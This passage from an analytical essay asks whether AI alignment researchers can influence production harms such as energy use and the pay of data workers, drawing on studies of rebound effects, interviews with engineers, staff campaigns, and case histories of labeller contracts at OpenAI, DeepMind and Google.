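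A safety researcher has much the same choices in her own experiments as anyone else. Mistral found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size, so generating the same text with a model a tenth as large would cause about a tenth of the impact. She could run her early tests on a smaller model and save the large one for the final tests. This won't work if she is studying something that only large models do, such as a sophisticated kind of deception.

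Her influence is greater when her work becomes part of a product. Suppose a service answers a billion prompts a day at an average of 0.24 Wh each, and she designs a monitor that checks every answer and adds 5% to the energy used. The monitor would use 4,380 MWh a year, about eight times as much as the month-long experiment above. Halving its energy use would save more than cancelling three such experiments. In this case she is in effect a model designer, and premise 3 is wrong about her. An interpretability researcher who studies small models on a few chips has no comparable opportunity to save energy.

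### Whether efficiency saves energy

These calculations assume that the energy someone saves stays saved. A researcher who needs fewer chips may only free them for another team, and a company whose model becomes cheaper to run may sell more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines it as

rebound = (1 − actual reduction in energy use ÷ expected reduction) × 100%.

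Suppose a lab does 100 experiments a year and halves the energy each one needs. If it then does 130, its energy use falls by 35% instead of 50%, and the rebound is 30%. If it does 200, the rebound is 100% and the lab saves nothing. Above 100%, efficiency increases energy use, which economists call backfire. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in the nineteenth century, when steam engines were becoming more efficient and coal use was rising.

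Estimates for whole economies are often lower. The same paper reports a simulation in which a 5% improvement in efficiency across all sectors had a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. The rebound for AI could be quite different, since developers have so far found uses for almost any amount of computing.

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training machine learning models would level off and then shrink during the decade if everyone adopted the best practices. Machine learning had used 10–15% of Google's energy in a sample week in each of three years. However, Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a steady share would still mean growing energy use.

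Morand and colleagues used the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models to test whether efficiency gains had reduced the environmental impact of training. Chips became exponentially more efficient from 2013 to 2025, but the energy used to train models also grew exponentially. The models trained on the most efficient chips tended to use the most energy. The environmental impact kept growing even in a simulation where electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019.

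Morand and colleagues describe their results as consistent with rebound, and this caution is right because the companies that can afford the newest chips also want the largest models. They might have trained large models even on worse chips. To measure the rebound, we would need to know how much computing these companies would have bought if efficiency had not improved. The sample is also limited, because Morand and colleagues could estimate training time for only 26% of the models in the database.

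Energy use has not always grown as fast as computing. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that over one period, data-centre workloads rose by 340% while energy use, excluding cryptocurrency, rose by 20–70%. Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in workloads. According to Morand and colleagues, energy use no longer grows so much more slowly than computing.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers would put even a thousandfold improvement in software into longer reasoning and wider use. There is little research to check this forecast against. Few of the environmental studies in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* considered wider changes in society, such as this kind of rebound.

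Efficiency gains have not stopped AI's energy use from growing, but nobody has shown that they save no energy. The saving an individual researcher calculates is best treated as an upper limit. The actual saving may be close to zero at a lab that keeps all its chips busy, because another team will use whatever chip time she gives up.

Cleaner electricity is less vulnerable to rebound because it frees no chips and, unless it is cheaper, gives nobody a reason to compute more. That makes choosing it a more reliable way to cut emissions than changing a model's design, though design changes may offer a larger reduction before rebound is counted. Morand and colleagues put emissions from the cleanest grids at 15–20 g per kWh, so a lab that starts at 400 g can cut the emissions from its electricity by at most a factor of 20 to 27. After that, those emissions grow with its energy use.

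*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite greater efficiency and more renewable power. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the emissions Google reported for its electricity fell over the last year of that period, although it used more electricity. Both can be true because the electricity figure excludes emissions from activities such as building data centres and making chips, and credits Google for the clean power it buys.

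### The figures that only developers have

Inside knowledge matters for energy as well as for suppliers. In 2019 researchers at the University of Massachusetts estimated that Google's automated search for a better model design had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues, who had access to the records, put it at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. The Massachusetts researchers had assumed average hardware and an average data centre, which made their estimate about five times too high. They had also assumed full-sized tasks when Google had used small ones, which explained most of the remaining difference. By 2022, more than 1,000 papers had cited the Massachusetts study.

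Outside estimates are sometimes close to a company's own figure. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt used about 0.3 Wh, and a few months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average was 0.34 Wh. But he didn't explain what the figure included, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The method matters a lot even for models that anyone can download. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between two measurements of the same version of Meta's Llama.

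The main obstacle to measuring the energy use of closed models is access. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that providers generally control the information needed to reproduce or verify a measurement. Only 131 of the 897 models in Epoch AI's database had both a published training time and a published number of chips. Morand and colleagues propose a standard table of eight items, such as the chip, the duration and the data centre's location. The people who ran the training would already know most of these. In 2021 Google employees could also look up the monthly carbon intensity of each data centre.

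A safety researcher at a lab could therefore add the table to her own papers, or ask for it in the report that accompanies a new model. This may take her only an afternoon, while an energy expert elsewhere may be unable to do it. She needs no knowledge of energy policy, and the published figures would help regulators and outside researchers who have it.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to report a model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to *VERA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models against the Act. The Act also calls for standards on reporting the resources that AI systems use, and includes environmental sustainability in voluntary codes of conduct. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises the documentation requirements for focusing on development and largely neglecting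 inference, which may use most of the energy.

Researchers can also document a figure without publishing it. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that AI companies' environmental reporting is still largely voluntary, uses inconsistent methods and gets little outside verification. It proposes compulsory disclosure for any training run above 10²³ operations, a threshold that GPT-3 passed in 2020, and for services that handle more than 10 million queries a day.

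The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report energy and water use only for a whole site, so the figures don't show what a particular model used. Onitiu and colleagues cite a *Guardian* report from April 2026 that American technology firms had successfully lobbied the EU to keep data-centre emissions secret. A researcher whose employer has lobbied for secrecy may be unable to publish the numbers even if they know them.

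The formulas give the effect of a choice but don't account for who is able to make it. The Google researchers who moved their training run could choose among their employer's data centres. Someone at a lab that rents all its chips at one site could calculate the same saving but would have no other site to move to.

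## Interviews, surveys and staff letters: what influence AI workers have

Several researchers have asked people who build AI systems and other software what they can change at work. Most were engineers with no connection to alignment, but their answers are relevant to premise 3, that alignment researchers have no special leverage. Staff at AI companies have also tried together to change their employers' decisions, and the results are more direct evidence of their influence than their own opinions of it.

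### Harms in somebody else's module

Programmers usually divide a large system into modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that this habit also affects how engineers think about responsibility. They interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

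The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with it was someone else's job. One engineer built translation demonstrations out of existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software because others had written it, and he left it to the client to deal with any bias in the translations. Another interviewee, who made general-purpose tools, compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment who can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels.

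This sounds a lot like the comparative-advantage defence. The translation engineer may have been right, since the client knows how it will use the system. But premise 4 requires the other person to do something about the harm, and the engineer had no evidence that the client would. One interviewee said nobody had given him time in his week for responsible AI. Some teams passed their ethics paperwork to contractors.

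The study barely covers production harms. The interviewees mostly talked about what customers might do with their software, and seldom about the people who had labelled the data. In their recommendations, Widder and Nafus suggest that companies should routinely ask suppliers whether labellers received an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods do. The interviews also don't show whether the engineers underestimated their own power. Some had clearly been left out of decisions. One man learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision, but would have liked the chance to be involved.

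Another engineer had more influence than her job title suggested. A client wanted her team to build a system to track garment workers. She saw in the client's videos that people worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew. She noticed the problem because she had to inspect the data, and an alignment researcher who reads her raters' comments might similarly notice an unreasonable time limit.

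For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners accepted some of the ethical responsibility themselves. They saw themselves as mediators who used their technical knowledge to turn broad instructions into products, within limits set by more powerful organisations. A researcher who hires raters on a fixed budget is in a similar position.

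### What engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The table lists some of the concerns and how many respondents raised each.

| Concern | Respondents |
|---|---|
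| Military uses | 17 |
| Privacy | 14 |
| Advertising | 13 |
| Surveillance | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 |
| People losing jobs to software | 3 |
| Underpaid data labellers | 1 |

Even the environmental example that Widder and colleagues quote is about the purpose of the software, which was a monitoring system for a livestock business. The survey asked about systems people had worked on, so respondents had little reason to think about their employers' suppliers, and their answers don't show that engineers are indifferent to data workers.

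The engineers had more success when their concerns didn't threaten the employer's plans. One reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his company investigated and found a data-entry mistake. Another objected to an app that would track employees' location at all times, and proposed switching the tracking off when they left the site. His manager agreed about privacy but rejected the change as too much work. A third worked for a payday lender and saw no point in complaining, because he objected to the business itself.

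Better pay for raters is probably most like the tracking app. A lab could agree to it without giving up any products, but it would have to spend money, and sympathetic managers often stop supporting a request when it requires money or staff time.

Some engineers avoided this obstacle by describing an ethical concern as a business problem. One researcher was worried about facial identification, which works out who is in a picture. He persuaded his managers to build verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by telling them the team was too small for the harder task. The argument that rushed raters make more mistakes also presents an ethical concern as a business problem, but a lab that gets good labels at low wages could ignore it.

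Refusing outright had mixed results. One engineer thought a hurried update to hospital software would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Other engineers resigned and their employers replaced them, though a few believed their departure had ended the project.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

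Widder and colleagues warn that their respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show how common any concern is. They recruited partly through the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. Widder's essay on the blog, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), ended by inviting readers to take what was apparently the same survey. People who finish an essay about ethics are probably more concerned about it than the average programmer. Widder also wrote in the essay that engineers with unmet concerns could move to another job with little or no loss of pay, but many respondents found this much harder.

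A later survey, conducted in 2024, covered 421 developers and did not rely on volunteers with a concern to report. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo that used this survey. Over half of the developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would go along with a questionable request.

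Interviews are good evidence of what people noticed, what a manager told them and why they kept quiet. They are weaker evidence of whether a complaint changed anything, because an engineer who resigns may never learn why a client cancelled. People may also make themselves look braver than they were, or think they had doubts at the time when the doubts came later.

AI workers can also underestimate their influence. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) drew on interviews with 40 developers and found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. A safety researcher might sincerely say that she has no influence over data work a few hours after deciding how long her raters get for each answer, so her statement would be poor evidence for premise 3.

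None of these samples was designed to represent alignment researchers, who may well have more power than most engineers. Only one of the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed worked at a large technology company at the time. Many of the others were contractors, whom clients could easily replace.

### Belfield's bargaining argument

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI researchers have considerable power over their employers because their skills are scarce and they share professional norms. He begins with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that individual researchers therefore had a lot of power. The remark is useful testimony because it comes from an employer.

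Belfield borrows a definition from labour economics, in which a group has bargaining power if it can impose costs on the other side by failing to agree, and can avoid or bear its own costs. AI specialists were well placed on both counts in 2020. Companies struggled to replace them, and products such as search engines needed constant maintenance. The specialists could also afford to leave, since even those with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

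Shared norms help AI workers act together. AI researchers went to the same conferences and published in the same places, so they had often met the people whose support they needed. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

His best example is Project Maven, an American military project for which Google supplied AI. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it, and in June the company announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Orr and Davis consider that case unusually clear-cut. Staff at several companies also wrote letters against work for American immigration agencies, with less obvious success.

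Belfield conceded that technology workers had few unions, and that non-disclosure agreements often kept them from speaking publicly even after they left their jobs. He also expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would reduce the power of those already employed unless demand grew as quickly. AI systems that could do researchers' work would have the same effect.

Widder and colleagues object that Belfield treats the AI community as a single group and bases his description on its most privileged academic members. Most of their interviewees built AI of some kind, but none felt part of an organised community. They disagree partly because their studies cover different workers. Belfield was writing mainly about corporate and academic laboratories in the United States and Europe, and his typical worker is much more like a researcher at a frontier lab than a contractor at an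 insurance firm.

His argument also explains why critics appeal to insiders on behalf of data workers. He notes that the Tech Workers Coalition has emphasised the gap in power between a researcher with a doctorate and somebody doing small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. An employer has to take a researcher's threat to leave seriously, whereas the platform can replace a labeller in minutes.

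### Two letters from lab staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

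The episode fits Belfield's definition closely. OpenAI could hardly have continued without nine-tenths of its staff, and the staff had little to lose because Microsoft had offered them jobs. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so the letter wasn't the only pressure on the board. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. They were defending their chief executive and their own money, whereas staff campaigning for data workers would usually have neither the chief executive's support nor a financial stake in the outcome.

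The staff overruled a board that was meant to put OpenAI's charitable mission ahead of its investors. This shows how much power staff can have, but it gives no assurance that they will use it to protect outsiders.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about how fast companies develop the most capable AI, launched with signatures from more than 1,100 employees. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed it. So many public signatures are good evidence of the shared norms that Belfield describes. They are weaker evidence of bargaining power, because a company that endorses its employees' letter may have already agreed with them. The staff could have persuaded their executives, or the executives could have welcomed a letter that put pressure on competitors. To tell which happened, we would need to know what the executives intended before the employees began to organise.

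### Whether the power extends to purchasing

Neither letter was about procurement, but Belfield's definition suggests that staff might influence it when their employer would be worse off refusing their demands than agreeing to them.

Suppose 200 researchers ask their lab to pay its raters $5 an hour more. The lab buys a million hours of rating a year, so the raise would cost $5 million a year, and replacing a researcher costs $1 million. If a refusal gives each researcher a 5% chance of leaving, the lab can expect to lose 10 of them, at a cost of $10 million, and it should agree. If the chance is only 1%, the expected cost is $2 million and the lab can safely refuse. These invented figures show that the number of signatures matters less than what the signatories would do if the lab refused.

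Few researchers would probably resign over someone else's hourly rate. But $5 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, and managers might agree to keep their staff content or to avoid bad publicity. Staff may therefore succeed with a modest request even when nobody believes they would leave, though they would find it much harder to make the lab give up a data centre.

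Belfield has an appendix on veto players, people who must agree before anything can change. Google needed engineers to build military AI, so engineers could block the work by refusing to do it. A veto can't raise raters' wages, because low pay is already the norm and the lab doesn't need alignment researchers' permission to continue it. The researchers would have to withhold some other work until the contract improved, which is more aggressive than declining a project. The exception is a team that uses the ratings itself. It could refuse to work with a particular supplier, and the lab would have to find another or do without the data.

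Belfield also says that experts are more persuasive when they can cite respected figures. Figures on energy are easier to get than figures on data workers' pay and conditions, which may be spread across the records of several subcontractors. An insider who wanted to improve data work might do best to ask for those records first.

Beyond these two letters, *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) covers 150 documented actions by technology workers. The collection can show which tactics workers have tried, but it can't reliably show how often they succeed, because attempts that end after a few private conversations seldom leave a record. Campaigns for Google's raters and on Amazon's climate policy test workers' influence over production harms more directly.

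### Whether influence runs out

A defender could accept that insiders have influence and still advise them to save it. If managers will listen to only two complaints from a researcher each year, and she uses one on raters' pay, she has one left when the company wants to rush a safety test. Her influence is then limited, like her time, so comparative advantage applies to both.

This argument is good when applied to personal goodwill but less convincing when applied to collective power. When a threat to resign succeeds, nobody has to leave, and the same people can threaten again later. An empty threat does more damage, because the employer will doubt the next one. Winning can also attract support. In April 2018, a campaign against Project Maven had 3,000 signatures. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out in protest against sexual harassment. The two causes were very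 different, so the larger number doesn't show that the first campaign helped the second, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google's staff had used up their influence in the spring.

Organisers can still run out of energy. Two Google employees who opposed a censored search engine for China complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A standing rule on raters' pay would prevent some of these repeated fights, because staff wouldn't have to contest every contract. None of the interview studies followed the same workers through several disputes, so they don't show how quickly goodwill recovers.

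An insider can also divide the work with her colleagues. Someone whose opinion the company needs on dangerous capabilities could sign a letter about data workers and let another person present it. Young calls this collective ability, and it uses up much less of each person's goodwill with the company. Asking for more money for the raters in one's own study may use up none if the request is an ordinary budget line.

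### The whistleblowing proposal

Insiders have information as well as bargaining power. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024), a post on the EA Forum and LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers shouldn't work at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind because their research helped the companies sell products and look responsible. He also criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs there.

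80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. It had also published material on the disadvantages. Another reader argued that if safety-minded people stayed away, people who cared less about safety would take the jobs.

In the discussion, Ellen suggested that current employees could instead give lawyers, regulators or the public evidence of harms the companies were already causing. He listed four kinds of harm, starting with those he thought easiest to trace to a company: the use of personal and copyrighted data, the treatment of workers, unsafe uses of AI, and pollution from data centres and chip factories. He told potential whistleblowers to see an attorney first.

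Ellen thought copyrighted data was the most promising subject for whistleblowing, because publishers could immediately use the evidence in court. He doubted that AI's pollution was very notable yet compared with the fossil-fuel industry's, and said an insider would need to do a lot of diligent research to document it. So although he strongly supports whistleblowing, he gives alignment researchers little reason to start with the environment.

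The treatment of data workers is a better candidate, since one contract or set of instructions could show what a lab pays and how long it allows for each task. But an interpretability researcher may never see such a document. According to Ellen, 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had complained about, a software engineering post on a lab's human data team, because it looked more focused on making AI capable than the original advertisement had suggested. That post might have taught someone more about how a lab treats its raters than many alignment jobs would.

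Whistleblower laws may also fail to protect an employee who leaks the contract. They usually cover people who report a breach of the law or a danger to the public, and low pay through a foreign contractor may be neither. She could lose her job and her access to the models she studies, and the lab would then lose her alignment work. The comparative-advantage defence implies that this would be a large loss, so whistleblowing makes most sense for serious harms that she has failed to stop in quieter ways.

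### What speaking up costs

Engineers described hardships well short of dismissal. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed was so distressed by an assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. Another, in the aid sector, said a director had told him his career there was more or less over. Immigrants on American H-1B visas, which depend on having an employer, risked having to leave the country if they couldn't find another job quickly.

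Financial security made it easier to object. Interviewees mentioned savings, parents who could help and, in one case, a life insurance payment. Well-paid researchers at frontier labs are more likely to have that security, so critics can reasonably expect more of them than of a contractor with a family to support. Even at those labs, a junior researcher on a visa takes a much greater risk by objecting than a senior colleague who could start at another lab next month.

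High status does not fully protect AI workers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the environmental harms and biases of large language models. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed concluded from the case that Google cared about ethics only until it affected the business. Such a dispute can therefore discourage people who were not involved.

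Confidentiality terms can expose workers to penalties for speaking out even after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees who criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Ordinary confidentiality clauses can still prevent an employee from naming a supplier or publishing its rates, but they don't stop her from asking her manager what the raters in her next study will earn.

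## Case histories of data work: who changed pay and conditions

Of the harms in AI production, the poor treatment of data workers is the hardest for a defender of the narrow mandate to leave to others, because alignment researchers commission some data work themselves. They can set the pay in their own studies, and the duty not to contribute to harm applies to them directly. If insiders have unusual influence anywhere in AI's supply chain, it should be over how raters are treated.

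The evidence comes from a few well-reported cases. In each, the questions are who set the terms, who tried to change them, what changed, and what losses followed.

### How alignment research came to buy ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that relies on people's comparisons of a model's answers. Engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's choices, and then adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. The usual formula is

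probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r is the score of each output. If A scores two points more than B, raters should prefer it 88% of the time. Suppose, though, that they are so rushed that they answer one question in five at random. They then choose A only about 80% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.4 points instead of 2. Researchers therefore have a technical reason to care about time limits as well as a moral one.

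The method became well known through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took a few seconds to choose between them. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for their Atari experiments took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. The computing cost about $25.

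Later papers show researchers making more decisions about the workers. For OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They chose them partly by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive text. They also surveyed the contractors, and 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that the pay was fair. That is encouraging, but freelancers who hope for more work have a reason not to complain to the client.

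Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, from the same year, describes how researchers recruited 324 people in the United States to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. These workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage. The researchers paid workers on Upwork $20 an hour. They warned workers about the content and told them to choose topics they could tolerate.

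The researchers in these studies chose where to recruit, whom to accept and what to warn people about. Premise 3 of the defence, that alignment researchers have no special leverage, is therefore false for studies like theirs, though it could still be true for a company's large commercial contracts. Practice also varies between studies. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins, 2023) summarises research on gaps in the ethical norms for using crowdworkers. Hawkins was in charge of operational ethics and safety at Google DeepMind, so the criticism came from inside a lab.

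### OpenAI and Sama

In January 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time magazine, revealed how OpenAI had bought labels for a safety filter from Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, many of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. By having Sama's workers label these passages to train the filter to detect such material, OpenAI helped to cause a production harm while trying to prevent a behaviour harm.

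OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for data labelling, under contracts worth $200,000. Sama's labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* quotes Time's calculation that OpenAI's rate was six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama told Time that its fee also had to cover offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour.

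Offering Sama more money might not have helped the workers, because Sama could have kept the increase. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so another $2 an hour for every labeller would have cost about $32,000 before tax. To be sure of raising wages, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write a minimum wage into the contract and check that the workers received it.

OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped to build the filter. It said that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental-health support, and that it had understood that one-to-one counselling was available. But the workers told Time, as MobileSyrup relates, that the counselling didn't help and that the demands of the job left little time for it. One said that Sama had repeatedly refused requests for an individual session. OpenAI may have believed what it said about counselling, but it could have checked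 with the labellers.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early and almost a year before Time's article. Windows Central, quoting Time, attributes the decision to the traumatic nature of the work. Sama had also begun a pilot project for OpenAI to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal in the United States. According to Time, Sama moved most of the roughly three dozen labellers off the explicit text and onto lower-paid work, without the monthly bonus they had received for handling it, and others lost their jobs.

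Time's article did more to help workers organise. In May 2023, 150 African AI workers voted to form a union of content moderators, who review disturbing posts and other material for technology companies. One of them, Richard Mathenge, had worked on the ChatGPT contract. Perrigo reports that in July Mathenge and three former colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate outsourcing by large technology companies. None of these accounts credits an OpenAI researcher with seeking better terms for the labellers.

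### DeepMind's rules for researchers

DeepMind changed its own terms for data work. It worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, to apply the non-profit's recommendations on buying data work, which the non-profit calls "data enrichment". *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes the result.

The Partnership on AI sets out five guidelines in *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources to Improve Conditions*. A researcher who commissions data work should:

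- pay every worker more than the local living wage
- run a pilot before the main project
- choose workers who are suited to the task
- give them instructions or training that somebody has checked
- set up a clear and regular way to communicate with them.

The pilot can affect pay directly. Suppose a researcher offers $5 for a task that she expects to take 20 minutes, or $15 an hour. If the pilot shows that the task takes 30 minutes, the real rate is $10 an hour, and she has to raise the price to $7.50 to pay what she intended. Without a pilot, the workers would earn less than she intended.

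According to the Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, DeepMind added a step to its existing review of research that used human data. This step determined whether the people in a study were research participants or data workers. Researchers filled in the same application forms for both, and staff from several teams reviewed data-work projects against the guidelines. DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team was available to help. DeepMind also decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would get cash instead of gift cards or vouchers.

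Some researchers wanted such guidance and were already looking for ways to share good practice. The Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that others worried about the cost and the extra time. DeepMind adopted the rules across the organisation anyway. This supports Goodin's idea of appointing a lifeguard. A researcher who studies deception doesn't need to be an expert on wages in Manila if a colleague can tell her the local living wage and her project can't start until she has budgeted for it.

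Nobody independent seems to have checked the results. DeepMind's teams reviewed the projects. A Partnership on AI staff member was on the team that introduced the changes, and DeepMind, a partner of the non-profit, gave permission to publish the case study. Both organisations had reason to present the work as a success, although the non-profit said it planned more work to find out where the changes fell short. The case study mainly describes how DeepMind adopted the rules and how they affected the organisation. It is good evidence that insiders can change a lab's procedures, but weaker evidence that raters' pay rose.

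### Google's raters and the $15 standard

Google sets some terms for raters and leaves others to its suppliers. In 2019 it told its contract-staff suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide certain benefits by 2020. RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the Australian company Appen, continued to pay the people who rated Google's search results and advertisements as little as $10 an hour. KQED reports that these raters could work no more than 29 hours a week, which left them without benefits such as health insurance. It also reports that Google said its suppliers managed "all employment terms". Workers told Vice that Google and RaterLabs gave contradictory answers about who was responsible for their pay.

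The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) began a campaign on the raters' behalf in 2022. It published a letter to Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's head of search, and raters then met Appen's chief executive. From January 2023 Appen paid them $14 or $14.50 an hour. According to the union's account in CODE-CWA's *Thousands of Alphabet Contract Workers Secure Historic Pay Raise*, this was the first raise in RaterLabs' history and covered an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people. In early February about 50 workers rallied at Google's headquarters. Later that month, Alba (2023) reported another increase in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, to $15 according to Vice.

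The union estimated in CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ* that the January increase was worth more than $10 million a year. That is plausible, because if 4,000 raters each gained $4 an hour and worked an average of 12 hours a week, the total would be about $10 million a year. The sum was tiny for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose revenue in 2022 was about $283 billion. It may have mattered more to Appen, unless Google increased what it paid for ratings.

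The gain was smaller than it looked. Search Engine Land's *Google’s search quality raters protest for higher pay* cites a 2012 interview with a rater who already earned $14.50 an hour, or about $19 in 2023 dollars. One rater doesn't establish the usual rate, but the comparison suggests some of the raise restored pay that inflation or earlier cuts had removed. Even at $15 an hour, someone who worked 29 hours every week would earn only $22,620 a year.

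In May 2023, half a dozen raters lost their jobs after criticising their working conditions and warning that these made Google's AI products less safe. The Alphabet Workers Union filed charges that named Google and Appen as joint employers. By late June, Appen had agreed to reinstate the raters with back pay, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). In its statement about the charges, the union said raters would still earn less than $15, which conflicts with the reports of a second raise. Either the raise hadn't reached everyone or the statement was out of date.

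In January 2024, Appen announced that Google was ending their contract. This shows how little a negotiated wage protects workers when the client can leave, though Google may have left for reasons other than the raters becoming more expensive.

### The disputes at GlobalLogic

By then Google was also using raters from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. These "super raters", some of them former teachers, graded and rewrote answers for Gemini and other AI products. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) puts their number at about 1,400.

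| Raters and period | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Appen raters before 2023 | About $10–13 |
| Appen raters from January 2023 | $14–14.50 |
| Appen raters after the second raise | $15 |
| Super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic | $28–32 |
| GlobalLogic workers hired later through agencies | $18–22 |

The GlobalLogic figures come from Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. GlobalLogic's lowest rate in the table is above Google's $15 standard, so its workers couldn't use that standard as Appen's raters had. They wanted fairer pay for similar jobs and more job security. Fraizer reports that 70% of promoted workers got no raise, and that agency staff earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

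Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on workers' online "social spaces" (Fortune, 2025) and fired him in February 2025. He and others complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that enforces the right to organise. But the Trump administration had left the board barely able to act, according to Fraizer. In April the workers published a letter demanding fairer pay and more secure jobs.

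GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. Later that year it laid off more than 200 contractors, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, a summary of reporting by Wired. These accounts mention no raise comparable to those at Appen.

The Partnership on AI's five guidelines, which Google DeepMind adopted for research, do not require equal pay for similar work or notice before a layoff. They might seem to cover these raters because DeepMind develops Gemini, and the raters' wages may have been above the living wage in many parts of the United States. But an insider could follow all five guidelines and still use a supplier that fires an organiser. The AWU made a broader demand, that Alphabet make sure its suppliers respected workers' legal rights.

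### Meta leaves Sama

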